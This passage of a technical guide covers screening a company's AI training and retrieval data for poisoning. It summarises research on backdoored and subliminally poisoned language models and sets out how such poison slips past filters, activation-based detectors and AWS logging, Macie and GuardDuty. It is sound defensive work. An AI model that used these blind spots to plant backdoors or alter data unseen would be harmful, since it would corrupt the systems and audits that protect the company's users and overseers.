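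A false positive rate of 0.07% would mean about 700 false alarms in the company's million documents, few enough for two people to read in a week. But to achieve that rate, the company would need a description of the attack. It might have one after another firm reports an attack, or when it searches for more documents like one that an employee has already found. For a first screening, the relevant figures are those for detection without a description.

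Even a well-instructed model cannot detect a wrong spending limit unless somebody also supplies the right one. Code is easier to screen because many mistakes are visible in the code itself. Programmers have long used static analysis, in which a program searches code for known unsafe patterns without running it. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested one such tool, Semgrep, on Python examples for fine-tuning. In the poisoned examples, she had kept the task description but replaced the secure code with vulnerable code that did the same job.

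Improta tested Semgrep on 1,200 examples, 60 of which were poisoned without a visible trigger. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, because the attacker leaves the input unchanged and expects the bad behaviour on ordinary requests. Semgrep found 35 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones, a detection rate of 58% and a false positive rate of 7%. When Improta raised the poisoned share to 20%, four out of five alarms were right, in large part because poisoned examples were more common. If only one example in 4,000 were poisoned and the rates from the first test held, about one alarm in 480 would be right.

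### Using a trained model's activations

The most expensive methods require training a model on the suspect data. The company then passes every record through the model and saves the activations, which are the numbers the model's internal layers compute while producing an answer. Two methods from 2018 use these activations to look for records that the model has learned to handle unusually.

Activation clustering is based on the assumption that a model can produce the same output for a poisoned record and a clean one through different internal activations. In an image classifier, for example, a real stop sign may activate units that respond to its shape and lettering, while a poisoned picture activates units that respond to the attacker's sticker. The analyst takes the activations from the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and uses a clustering algorithm to divide them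 into two groups. If one group looks suspicious, often because it is much smaller, the analyst inspects or removes the records in it.

A program set to sort data into two groups will always produce two, even when the data is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, therefore adds a threshold to suppress spurious groups, which reduces but does not eliminate false positives on clean data.

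Spectral signatures rest on a related assumption, that the poisoned records together stretch the activations in one direction. Let R(xᵢ) be the activations for record i and R̄ their average over all records. The analyst finds v, the direction in which the activations vary most, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each record then gets the score

sᵢ = ⟨R(xᵢ) − R̄, v⟩²,

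the square of its distance from the average along v. The analyst removes the records with the highest scores. In 2022, researchers adapted the method to program code by using several directions instead of one, since code varies in more ways than pictures do.

This is hard when few records are poisoned, probably because they add so little variance. If a share ε of the records is poisoned and the averages of the poisoned and clean records are a distance Δ apart, that gap adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. At 20% poison this is 0.16Δ². At the company's one in 4,000 it is 0.00025Δ², or 640 times less, so ordinary differences between travel policies and invoices could easily exceed it.

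Improta ran both methods on her poisoned code with three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. With all three, spectral signatures wrongly flagged 10% of the records in a clean dataset, as one would expect if the detector simply removed the highest-scoring tenth. With 5% poison, the method worked best on CodeT5+, where it caught 28% of the poisoned records and 14% of the records it flagged were poisoned. On CodeBERT, only 5% of the flagged records were poisoned, no better than choosing records at random. At 20% poison, far more than most attackers could expect to insert, the method still caught only a quarter of the poisoned records on CodeT5+.

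Activation clustering was less predictable. It wrongly flagged from 1% to 61% of the clean dataset, depending on the model and the grouping method. It sometimes found 60% or 70% of the poisoned records, but usually at least half of what it flagged was clean.

These results are weak, but the test was demanding because Improta's attack had no trigger, and both methods rely on the model learning a distinctive feature of the poisoned records. Earlier studies had moderate success against poisoned code with explicit triggers. Improta's models were also much smaller than those behind current assistants, and results from 1,200 examples are weak evidence about a dataset of a million. A company could reasonably use these methods as a second check on a small, important dataset. The 2026 imaging study flags a record only when both methods agree, which produces fewer alarms but misses any poisoned record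 that either method misses.

These methods are also unsuitable for screening each document a colleague adds to the knowledge base, because they need a trained model. The company can repeat them before each round of fine-tuning.

### When the contamination is not in the text

All the methods above check the records for signs of contamination, but two lines of research show that a model can learn a behaviour from data that does not contain it.

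In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and reply, both random sequences of tokens, and kept them out of the training data. They then inserted other text that would move the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret pair would have. Anyone using this method needs to be able to add text to the training data, know the target model's tokenizer and general design, and have enough computing power to train a similar model first, but doesn't need to know the target model's exact size.

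The experiments used models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. The test for the secret was to give each model the secret prompt and check whether each correct token of the reply was among the model's 20 most likely choices. For an untouched model, this would happen about once in 2,500 tries. The probability of an untouched model matching the largest poisoned model's result by chance was around 10⁻⁵⁵, although poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the poisoned model's training tokens. The poisoning did not lower its scores on standard tests.

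A search of the dataset for the trigger or the unwanted reply would therefore find nothing. But the inserted text was mostly a jumble of unrelated words, which is why the NVIDIA classifier caught all of it. Bouaziz and colleagues also inserted the same samples repeatedly, so deduplication would probably have removed many copies. The researchers expect that further work could make the samples less conspicuous.

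In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a "student" model acquires a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data the teacher generated. The data need not be gibberish, and it has no apparent connection with the trait. In one example, students came to favour owls after training on strings of numbers. Removing references to owls from such data would have no effect, because it contains none.

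The effect requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, meaning that both started from the same pretrained weights. Draganov and colleagues recount that it fell almost to zero when one of Alibaba's Qwen models trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. An attacker would therefore need to know which base model the company uses and be able to supply the company with data generated by a version of that model.

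*Phantom Transfer* removes this condition. Draganov and colleagues used a teacher model with a hidden liking for a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, to write short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The preference passed from Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1 and several open models. Its strength was hard to predict. After training on the pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests, while Gemma 4 named him in 6%. Models trained on clean versions of the data never named him.

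Every record in the main datasets was poisoned, but the word-frequency filter flagged only 4% to 5% of them. Without a description of the attack, GPT-5.1-mini flagged at most 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it had flagged in clean data. With a full description, including the target, it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8%. Some of these records had faint traces of the target, such as the British phrase "bin liners" in a list of things people forget to buy for a party.

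The following table gives the share of tests in which GPT-4.1 Mini named the target as its favourite after training on the screened data.

| Screening | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a random tenth of the records | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1-mini with a description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
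| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewording every answer with another model | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than deleting records at random. However, the researchers ran this method and activation clustering on embeddings from a separate model, not on the activations of the model they had fine-tuned, so neither was fully tested. Each percentage comes from about 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. Rewording cut the Reagan figure from 78% to 24% on this model, although Draganov and colleagues call its effect marginal. Rewording was less effective on the larger GPT-4.1, and no method in the table worked for all four targets.

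This attack is unlikely to explain 250 bad documents among a million. Its success depended on the share of poisoned records, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted. When 40% of the records were poisoned, a dataset of 5,000 had the same effect as one of 10,000. In the version with a trigger, half the records were poisoned. An attacker would have to supply a large part of the company's fine-tuning data, which could happen if the company bought a ready-made set of questions and answers written by another model.

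For a purchase like that, passing every filter is weak evidence that the data is safe. Draganov and colleagues did not formally test human reviewers, but the answers looked harmless to them too. The company should find out which model wrote the collection, who operated it and what instructions it had, and enter this in the provenance record. If the supplier cannot say, the company has good reason to leave the collection out, or at least to fine-tune a model on it and test that model before any employee uses it.

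## What S3 access logs record and what they miss

Anyone with write access to the bucket can still change the documents after the company has screened them and signed the manifest. Comparing hashes shows that a file has changed, but not who changed it or when. S3 offers three records that can help, all of them off by default. Server access logs list requests made to a bucket, CloudTrail data events list operations on individual objects and who performed them, and S3 Metadata journal tables list changes to objects.

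### Three records of one upload

Suppose a colleague replaces the travel policy in the bucket at 14:05. If server access logging is on, S3 adds a line to the log with the time, the requester, the IP address, the operation, the file's name and size, and the result, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format*. The requester is a user or a role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* notes that the log lacks session details, such as whether the colleague logged in with a second factor. The version ID field records only a version that the request asked for, so it will not show which version the upload created.

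S3 delivers these logs "on a best-effort basis", usually within a few hours. AWS warns in *Logging requests with server access logging* that the logging "is not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". AWS rarely loses a record, but a record may arrive very late or twice. The usage reports that come with the AWS bill may count requests that are missing from the log, which would show that the log is incomplete but not which requests are missing.

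CloudTrail is AWS's service for recording activity in an account. Its data event for the same upload records the user or role, how the colleague got that role, whether they used a second factor, the IP address and the details of the request. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* gives a typical delivery delay of five minutes, but describes this delivery as best-effort too. CloudTrail can also sign its log files so an investigator can tell whether someone has altered them. Server access logs have no such protection, according to AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3*.

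CloudTrail data events do not record actions taken by lifecycle rules, which customers set up to move or delete files automatically. If a badly written rule deletes safety warnings after a year, the assistant may start giving dangerous advice. The deletion would appear in both of the other records but not in the data events.

A journal table gets a new row whenever somebody creates or deletes an object or changes its metadata. The row includes the object's version ID and size and the IP address the change came from. The requester column holds only an AWS account number or the name of an AWS service, so it does not distinguish between employees who share an account. Journal tables do not record reads. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 3* gives a typical delay of 15 minutes and says there is no separate charge for generating the records, though a company should check the current price list.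 AWS's *Metadata table limitations and restrictions* says the feature is available only in certain regions.

| | Server access logs | CloudTrail data events | Journal tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | No | No |
| Includes reads | Yes | Yes | No |
| Identity of the requester | User or role | User or role, with session details | AWS account or service |
| Includes deletions by lifecycle rules | Yes | No | Yes |
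| Typical delay | A few hours | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Completeness | Not guaranteed | Best effort | Catches up with the bucket eventually |
| Charge, apart from storage and queries | None if delivered to a bucket | $0.10 per 100,000 events | None, according to AWS |

### No hash to compare with the manifest

None of these records can replace hashing the file. Server access logs have no field for a content hash, either as text files or in the version that AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* describes. The long, random-looking string in the line for a Compute checksum job is a request identifier, though an engineer could easily mistake it for a hash. The file's size is of little help, since replacing one digit of an account number with another doesn't change it.

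AWS does not list a content hash among the information that CloudTrail data events capture. AWS's sample upload event for S3 Tables, a related service for tabular data, includes the number of bytes and the new version ID. CloudTrail's log validation uses hashes of the log files, not of the documents.

Journal tables come closest. AWS's *S3 Metadata journal tables schema* describes the ETag column as a hash of the object that reflects changes to its contents, not its metadata. A new ETag is therefore a good reason to look at a file, but it isn't comparable with the SHA-256 hashes in the manifest. Another column may contain "SHA256", but this only names the algorithm used for the object's checksum, and the table doesn't include the checksum itself.

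The company can still combine the logs with its manifest. When a log record of a new file version arrives, a program can hash that file and compare the hash with the approved value, without waiting for the next audit of all million documents.

### Turning on write logging

To record writes, the company creates a trail, a CloudTrail configuration that selects events and delivers them to a bucket. An engineer opens the CloudTrail console, chooses "Create trail", picks a bucket for the logs, preferably in a separate account, and turns on encryption and log file validation. The engineer then selects data events for S3 and enters a custom selector. For a bucket named training-data, the selector looks like this:

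```json
[{
  "Name": "Writes to the training bucket",
  "FieldSelectors": [
    {"Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"]},
    {"Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::S3::Object"]},
    {"Field": "readOnly", "Equals": ["false"]},
    {"Field": "resources.ARN",
     "StartsWith": ["arn:aws:s3:::training-data/"]}
  ]
}]
```

Without the "readOnly" line, the trail would also record reads. The last condition limits the trail to one bucket, which keeps the cost down but leaves a gap if a colleague copies the training files to another bucket. Prowler, a tool that audits cloud settings, therefore has a check called *CloudTrail trail records all S3 object-level API operations for all buckets*, which requires write logging for all current and future buckets. A company that follows this advice should exclude the bucket that holds the logs. ramimac.me's *A Guide to S3 Logging* (2023) warns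 that logging could otherwise loop, because delivering each log file creates another event to log.

The engineer can search the logs with Athena, an AWS service that runs SQL queries on files in S3. Part 2 of AWS's series includes a command that creates the necessary table. The following query on that table lists successful writes by anyone other than the approved upload program:

```sql
SELECT eventtime, eventname, sourceipaddress,
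       useridentity.arn AS who,
       json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') AS file
FROM cloudtrail_s3_events
WHERE account = '111122223333'
  AND region = 'eu-west-1'
  AND "timestamp" BETWEEN '2026/10/05' AND '2026/10/06'
  AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.bucketName')
      = 'training-data'
  AND readonly = 'false'
  AND errorcode IS NULL
  AND coalesce(useridentity.sessioncontext.sessionissuer.arn,
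               useridentity.arn, 'unknown')
      <> 'arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/approved-uploader'
ORDER BY eventtime;
```

Several of AWS's sample queries select operations by name, such as PutObject and DeleteObject. These queries would miss an attacker who uploaded a file in parts, because that kind of upload finishes with a different operation. Selecting every operation that is not read-only avoids this. The "coalesce" expression handles anonymous writers, who may have no identity in the record. Without it, the query could leave out their writes, which are the most suspicious, because SQL drops a row if it has to compare a missing value with the approved role.

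For a frozen training set, the engineer can drop the identity condition, since nobody should be writing to it and the query should return nothing. A shared knowledge base is harder to monitor because many employees edit it every day, and each of them would have to be on the approved list. With journal tables, the engineer can instead list every new object version and filter out those whose version IDs are in the manifest. Any version that remains is unapproved, even if an approved employee uploaded it.

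The CloudTrail check can be automated. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, the events in a trail are also available in Amazon EventBridge, which can alert someone or start a program when an event matches a rule.

### What the events cost

At $0.10 per 100,000 data events, logging one read of each of the company's 1,000,000 documents costs $1. Logging a fine-tuning job that reads them all three times costs $3. If the assistant fetched five documents from the bucket for every answer, it would make 4.32 million reads a day, which would cost about $1,600 a year to log. Logging 1,000 uploads a day costs about 37 cents a year. Storing and searching the logs costs extra, and Athena charges $5 for each terabyte it scans.

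Logging 10 billion reads costs $10,000. A developer training on a very large collection of small files would pay that for every pass through the data. The developer might log only writes, or pack the small files into larger ones to reduce the number of reads. Packing makes the log less precise, because an event for a large file does not show which original records the job used.

AWS recommends turning on all three records for complete coverage. The ramimac.me guide, which predates journal tables, argues against turning everything on because data events quickly become expensive. It recommends server access logs for every non-public bucket, and data events where the volume is reasonable and the company wants to detect unauthorised reads or writes. Cost is a weak reason to skip data events for a bucket of a million documents.

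### Events that nobody recorded

The most serious gap occurs when nobody has turned on logging before an incident, because turning it on afterward does not recover the earlier events. CloudTrail's default history can give a false impression of coverage because, as AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains, it includes bucket creation and changes to a bucket's access policy, but not reads and writes of objects. Server access logging may also miss some requests during the first hour after someone turns it on. An intruder with administrator rights could switch off a trail, so AWS recommends setting an alarm for changes to trails.

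CloudTrail also leaves out requests that fail authentication, such as those sent with invalid credentials, but server access logs include them. Both logs record requests from users who have valid credentials but lack permission.

Some refused requests appear in neither log. A company can connect servers in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network on AWS, to S3 through a VPC endpoint, which has its own policy on which requests may pass. If that policy refuses a request, S3 delivers no record of it to the requester or the bucket's owner. Requests refused by the policy or at login never changed a document, so the company misses a warning of attempted access but no actual contamination.

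*The Invisible Footprint* (April 2026), from the data-security company Varonis, described another gap, involving anonymous requests. These carry no credentials and normally work only on public buckets. The researchers sent them through a VPC endpoint and looked for CloudTrail events in the endpoint's account and the bucket owner's account.

If the same account owned the VPC endpoint and the bucket, CloudTrail recorded the request as a management or data event but not as a network activity event, the type that separately records calls made through VPC endpoints. If another account owned the bucket, the endpoint's owner got no CloudTrail event. The bucket's owner got a management or data event if the endpoint policy allowed the request, but neither account got an event if the policy refused it.

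AWS has since changed this behaviour. In a statement Varonis published, AWS said that CloudTrail now logs all anonymous requests to external S3 buckets through VPC endpoints as network activity events and delivers them to the endpoint's owner. The owner still has to turn on network activity events.

The gap mattered mainly for theft, since an intruder on one of the company's servers could have copied files to an outside bucket without leaving an event in its CloudTrail logs. An intruder on the training server could also have fetched poisoned files from a public bucket without leaving an event there. But anonymous writes to the company's own bucket did produce a record, and Varonis describes no real attack that used the gap.

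### Records that arrive after the answer

At ten answers a second, the assistant gives 3,000 answers during CloudTrail's five-minute delay, 9,000 during a journal table's 15 minutes, and 108,000 if a server access log takes three hours. Only answers that use the altered document are at risk. If one question in 1,000 concerns that document, about 3, 9 or 108 employees would get an answer based on it before the record arrived. More would get one while somebody read the alert and decided what to do.

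The company can avoid much of this by having the indexing program wait an hour after each upload. The CloudTrail event will usually arrive within that time, and an alert can keep the document out of the vector index. But an event may be late or missing, so it would be safer for the program to index a new version only after finding a record of the upload and checking the file's hash.

Someone searching the logs can also miss late records, because an event from just before midnight may end up in the next day's folder. The query above covers two days for this reason.

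Despite the delay, logs can reveal a change that a periodic hash audit misses. Suppose an attacker replaces a price list at 1 a.m., the indexing program reads it at 2, and the attacker restores the original at 3. An audit at 4 will find that every hash matches the manifest, but the false prices are already in the vector index. CloudTrail will normally have recorded both writes. A journal table should also have rows for them, though some columns may be blank if the attacker overwrote the file very quickly.

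### Writes by people with permission

In many cases of contamination, the log is complete and arrives on time but shows nothing unusual. When an authorised supplier uploads a false document, or an employee uploads a draft price list by mistake, the log records the right account, an expected IP address and a normal time of day. The query for unexpected writes would filter out these uploads if they came through the approved upload program.

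A thief who uses an employee's password is somewhat easier to spot. The event will name the employee, but it may also show an unfamiliar IP address or a login without a second factor. It won't show those clues if the thief works from the employee's own laptop.

The records are less useful when uploaders share an identity. If staff upload documents through a web form, the form's server writes to S3 under its own role, so all 250 contaminated documents could have the same requester and IP address as thousands of sound ones. The form can store the employee's name in each object's metadata, which journal tables include, but anyone who can write to the bucket directly can enter any name there.

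### Vector indexes and directory buckets

The assistant answers from the vector index, so it does not open the original documents. If the indexing program read a document once on Monday night and the assistant used chunks of it in 500 answers on Tuesday, the S3 logs for the document bucket would record the one read but none of the 500 answers. They also would not record an attacker changing a chunk directly in the index.

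The company therefore has to log the index separately. Operations in Amazon S3 Vectors, an AWS service for storing embeddings, are not S3 object events, so a trail that selects only ordinary S3 objects will miss them. AWS's *Working with S3 Vectors and vector buckets* notes that the service has a different namespace from S3. AWS lists five data events for S3 Vectors, including QueryVectors for a search and PutVectors for adding vectors to an index. CloudTrail marks searches as read-only and additions and deletions as writes, so a write-only trail for the index would record tampering but not employees' questions. Also recording one search per answer would add 864,000 events a day, which would cost about $315 a year at the usual price.

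CloudTrail could not log searches and index changes in Amazon OpenSearch Serverless, a managed search service, until November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon OpenSearch Serverless now adds audit logs for data plane APIs* (2025). Whichever index the company uses, the assistant should also save the identifiers of the chunks it supplied to the model for each answer, because a record of a search does not establish which passages reached a particular employee.

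Directory buckets, which S3 Express One Zone uses for fast access, can leave a similar gap in the logs. CloudTrail records the creation and deletion of these buckets by default, but the company has to turn on data events to record reads and writes of the objects. AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024) announced this option in July 2024. Objects in directory buckets have their own resource type, AWS::S3Express::Object, so if an engineer copies the approved training files to a directory bucket to speed up a training run, the selector shown earlier will not record changes to the copy. Journal tables will not record them either, because they cover only general purpose buckets.

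### Identity, timing and scope

Logs become most useful once someone has found a bad document. Suppose an employee notices a wrong account number on Friday. The CloudTrail event shows whose credentials were used to change the file at 14:05 on Tuesday, although it cannot prove that their owner made the change. A second search may show that the same credentials wrote to 37 other files that afternoon. Reviewers could then start with those 37 documents instead of the whole million.

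Read events help show how far the damage spread. A fine-tuning job that finished reading the file at noon on Tuesday used the old account number, but one that read the current version at 15:00 used the false one. If a job requested each file by version ID, the server access log records the exact version, so investigators don't have to infer it from the time.

The logs do not record the contents of files, so they do not help reviewers decide which of the 37 files are false. Amazon Macie, an AWS service, does read stored files, but only to find sensitive data such as personal details and passwords.

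## What Amazon Macie inspects and why it does not test for poisoning

Amazon Macie searches files in S3 for sensitive data, such as passport numbers and passwords, and reports buckets whose settings expose them to outsiders. According to AWS's *What is Amazon Macie?*, the service uses machine learning and pattern matching. AWS built both techniques to recognise types of sensitive data. Macie does not test for poisoning because it does not check whether a document is true or how training on it would change a model.

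### How Macie selects and reads files

Automated discovery, one of Macie's two ways of scanning files, reads a sample of them and is on by default for new Macie customers. Each day it groups files with similar metadata, such as folder, file name extension and date of last change, and selects some from each group. According to AWS's *How automated sensitive data discovery works*, Macie prioritizes new and changed files and does not reread a file that is unchanged since its last analysis. The first results can take 48 hours or longer, depending on how much data there is.

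AWS warns that no single sample is "guaranteed to be conclusive". Suppose 250 of the company's million documents contain customers' passport numbers, and Macie reads 10,000 documents chosen at random. It has a 92% chance of reading at least one of the 250, but on average it will read only two or three, so the company would learn that some documents contain passport numbers but not where most of those documents are.

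To have every file read, the company can run a discovery job and choose which buckets to cover and what share of files to sample. Jobs can run once, daily, weekly or monthly, and AWS says repeat runs evaluate only new or modified files. By default, an account's jobs can analyse 5 terabytes a month. A million documents averaging 100 kilobytes would use a fiftieth of that.

In both kinds of scan, Macie compares the text with a set of identifiers. AWS supplies the managed identifiers, which cover credentials, financial information, health information and other personal data, according to AWS's *Quick reference*. AWS lists its secret access keys and private encryption keys among the items in the default set for automated discovery. The company can add custom identifiers, each made up of a regular expression (a formula for a text pattern) and, optionally, keywords that must appear nearby. For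 example, a custom identifier could match the letter E followed by six digits, but only near the word "employee".

When an identifier matches, Macie creates a sensitive data finding with a severity rating, the file name and the type of data. The finding lists up to 15 locations of the data, such as the row and column in a spreadsheet. Macie creates a policy finding when a bucket has risky settings. It keeps both kinds of finding for 90 days and sends them to EventBridge for alerts.

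When an engineer requests samples of the sensitive data Macie found, Macie compares the file's current ETag with the one in the finding and does not return the samples if they differ. This detects a change to the file only if the file already had a finding and someone requests samples, so it can't replace checking the manifest.

### Files that Macie skips

Macie reads only objects in general purpose S3 buckets, and only in six storage classes. AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats* excludes S3 Glacier Deep Archive, S3 Express One Zone and all directory buckets, so Macie cannot inspect a copy of the training data stored in any of these.

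The file format also matters. The following table combines AWS's list of supported formats with the size limits in the *Amazon Macie 사용자 가이드*, the Korean edition of the Macie user guide, last updated in July 2025.

| Format | Supported? | Largest file Macie will analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, CSV, JSON, JSON Lines | Yes | 20 GB |
| Parquet, Avro | Yes | 8 GB |
| gzip, ZIP | Yes | 8 GB compressed |
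| TAR | Yes | 20 GB |
| PDF | Yes | 1,024 MB |
| Word, Excel | Yes | 512 MB |
| Text compressed with zstd | No | |
| TFRecord | No | |
| Arrow | No | |
| PowerPoint | No | |
| Images, audio, video | No | |

Several of the unsupported formats are common in machine learning. Publishers often compress large text datasets with zstd, Google's TensorFlow has its own format, TFRecord, and Hugging Face's dataset library stores data in Arrow files. The lack of image support also affects ordinary documents. A scanned invoice saved as a PDF is a picture, so Macie may find no text in it, even though the company's indexing program could extract the text and pass it to the assistant.

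AWS calls a file "unclassifiable" if its format or storage class is unsupported. Macie skips these files, but its inventory shows how many each bucket contains and how much space they take up. An engineer should check those figures before relying on a scan with no findings. Automated discovery also requires a recognised file name extension, so it would skip a plain text file named "part-00017".

The limits for archives are stricter than the table shows. Macie unpacks at most 10 GB from one archive and 3 GB for each file inside it. A 1 GB gzip file that expands to 4 GB of text is well below the 8 GB limit but exceeds the limit for an unpacked file. If the archive's metadata shows that it is too large, Macie does not unpack it. If the archive turns out to be too large after unpacking has started, Macie stops and reports on the part it has processed. Macie also spends at most ten hours on any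 one file.

Macie can read an encrypted file only if it has access to the key, and it cannot scan a bucket if the bucket's permissions block it. It also works separately in each AWS region, so turning it on in Ireland does not cover a bucket in Virginia.

Macie reads the latest version of a file, which may not be the one the model learns from. If an employee removes a customer's phone number from a document and uploads the corrected version, Macie will not find the number. But a training job that requests the earlier, approved version by its ID will still read it.

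The company can avoid most of these gaps by scanning documents in the holding area, before the preparation program compresses or converts them. At the latest, it should scan them before they become tokens, because a passport number stored as a series of token numbers will not match Macie's patterns, even in a supported format such as Parquet.

### Full coverage and false documents

Suppose the company has removed all of these obstacles, so that all million documents are plain text in an ordinary bucket and a discovery job reads each one. The 250 contaminated documents recommend a dangerous way to restart a machine, but they contain no personal data or passwords. Macie will create no findings for them because nothing in them matches any of its identifiers.

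Automated discovery could even make the bucket look safer. It starts each bucket that contains data at a sensitivity score of 50, raises the score when it finds sensitive data, and lowers it when it reads a file without any. Sampling any of the 250 documents would therefore lower the score, and the bucket could end up labeled "Not sensitive", which isn't evidence that the documents are fit for training.

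Macie does not detect poisoning, even when a poisoned document contains sensitive data. It can recognise international bank account numbers (IBANs) from more than 50 countries and regions, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Macie User Guide*. If a thief replaces a supplier's IBAN with their own, Macie can report before and after the change that the file contains an IBAN. It has no record of which account belongs to the supplier, so neither finding would reveal the substitution.

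The company can overcome many of the coverage limits by converting files, moving them or asking AWS for a higher monthly quota. Macie can then search more documents for sensitive data, but it still does not test them for false statements or backdoors.

### Searching for a known trigger or account number

A custom identifier can help once somebody knows exactly what text to look for. Suppose an employee has found a false invoice with the account number GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32. This regular expression finds the number with or without the spaces:

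```text
GB82\s?WEST\s?1234\s?5698\s?7654\s?32
```

The engineer enters the pattern as a custom identifier and runs a new one-time job on every file in the bucket. Adding it to automated discovery would not be enough, because Macie would not reread unchanged files it had already analysed. Each job accepts up to 30 custom identifiers, which should be enough for a single incident.

CloudTrail can list the other files that someone changed with the same credentials, while Macie can find the account number in files that came from a different account or arrived before logging began. A short script could also search for the number and, unlike Macie, could read zstd files. Macie is more convenient for a mixed collection because it already extracts text from PDFs, Word documents and ZIP archives.

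The same method works for a backdoor trigger such as "BadMagick" from the tests by Draganov and colleagues. But a simple pattern will miss the trigger if the attacker adds a hyphen or replaces the Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. A pattern is also of little use if the trigger is a grammatical structure, or if the poisoned text never contains the trigger, as in the experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues.

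If the trigger is a common phrase such as "as discussed last week", the job could flag thousands of genuine emails, and a reviewer would have to decide which ones an attacker wrote. The search could also flag the security team's own report on the incident, because a match shows only that the phrase is present. If there are no matches, the team knows only that Macie did not find this pattern in the files it read.

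This search also doesn't validate data at runtime, because Macie has no part in the assistant's retrieval step and the assistant answers questions for a full day between discovery cycles. The company could keep new documents out of the vector index until a Macie job has scanned them, but it would have to build that delay into its indexing program.

### Exposed buckets and sensitive data

Macie does reduce the risk of poisoning indirectly. For example, a policy finding may warn that a bucket has become public. The engineer then needs to check whether outsiders can write to the bucket or only read it. With write access, anyone could add a document to the knowledge base. Outsiders who can only read the bucket cannot poison the data directly, but they can study genuine documents and make a false one look similar. Closing the bucket to the public will not stop someone who has stolen an employee's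 write key.

Macie fully monitors up to 10,000 buckets per account, giving priority to those created or changed most recently. In an account with more buckets, one that holds a frozen training set could therefore lose full monitoring. Few companies have that many buckets in one account, but those that do could keep their training data in a separate account.

Personal data that does not belong in the training set or the knowledge base is a form of contamination. If an employee uploads a spreadsheet of customers' passport numbers by mistake, the assistant may show it to any colleague who asks a related question, and a model fine-tuned on it may memorise and repeat some of the numbers. Macie is well suited to finding this kind of contamination, provided the company scans the data before training the model or building the index.

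Even here, the company should not treat a finding as a complete list of what to delete, because Macie counts only the first 1,000 full names and the first 1,000 postal addresses in a file. If a training file contains the details of 50,000 customers, withdrawing the whole file and rebuilding it from cleaned records would be safer.

Credentials deserve the quickest response. Anyone who reads a document containing an AWS secret access key and its key ID may be able to act with that key's permissions, which could include writing to the training bucket. Deactivating the key after a Macie finding could prevent a later poisoning attack, but it would not repair documents already changed.

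### GuardDuty's checks on access and malware

Macie no longer analyses users' behaviour or looks for anomalies in CloudTrail records, according to Tutorials Dojo's study notes, *Amazon Macie*, which recommend Amazon GuardDuty for detecting threats. Some older advice recommends Macie for detecting suspicious access to files, but that advice refers to Macie Classic, an earlier version that AWS has discontinued.

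GuardDuty analyses AWS logs, including CloudTrail management events and S3 data events. According to AWS, it uses lists of malicious addresses and machine learning to identify unexpected and possibly unauthorised activity. If a thief uses a stolen key from a known malicious address, GuardDuty may raise an alert without anyone having to write a query. It has little to detect when an authorised supplier uploads a false document at the usual time. Its alerts also concern access to a file, not what the file contains, so somebody still has to read the file or compare it with the approved version.

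A separate feature, GuardDuty Malware Protection for S3, scans stored files for malicious software. It is useful for the holding area, especially if suppliers deliver models as well as documents. Some developers save models in Python's pickle format, which can carry code that runs when somebody opens the file. A scan might recognise such code, but it will not detect a backdoor in the model's weights or false payment details in a text file, because neither requires malicious code.

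By default, the malware scan accepts files of up to 100 GB, far larger than Macie's limits. It can extract up to 100,000 files from one object and open nested archives up to 100 levels deep. AWS's *Quotas in Malware Protection for S3* lists a limit of 25 protected buckets per account in each region, so a company with many buckets should start with those that receive files from outside.

### Five cases compared

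The table below assumes that Macie jobs read every supported file, that GuardDuty is on, and that a program regularly compares the bucket with a signed manifest. It also assumes that CloudTrail data events are on, except in the third case, where they were off when the contamination happened.

| Case | S3 logs | Macie | GuardDuty | Manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen write key to replace an approved document | The write, the identity used and the IP address | Any sensitive data in the new version, but not the replacement itself | Possibly an alert, if the address or activity is suspicious | A hash mismatch |
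| An authorised supplier uploads false documents, which reviewers approve | Ordinary uploads from the supplier | Nothing, unless they contain sensitive data | Probably nothing | Nothing, because the hashes match |
| Somebody contaminates documents before logging begins | No record of the original writes | Any sensitive data still in the files | Nothing, unless GuardDuty was already on | A mismatch only if the manifest predates the contamination |
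| An attacker writes directly to the vector index | Nothing in the document bucket's logs; a separate event if the company logs the index | Nothing | Nothing from the document bucket's events | Nothing, unless the company also has hashes for the index |
| An employee uploads a file of customers' personal data by mistake | Who uploaded the file and when | The type of data and some of its locations | Probably nothing, or a malware alert if the file is infected | An unlisted file if uploaded after approval; nothing if already approved |

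## Checking data against its approved version at the moment it is read

S3 logs, Macie and periodic hash audits may reveal an altered passage only after the assistant has used it. The program that assembles the assistant's prompt can catch the change earlier by comparing each of the five retrieved chunks with its approved version before sending it to the model.

### From the prompt back to the source document

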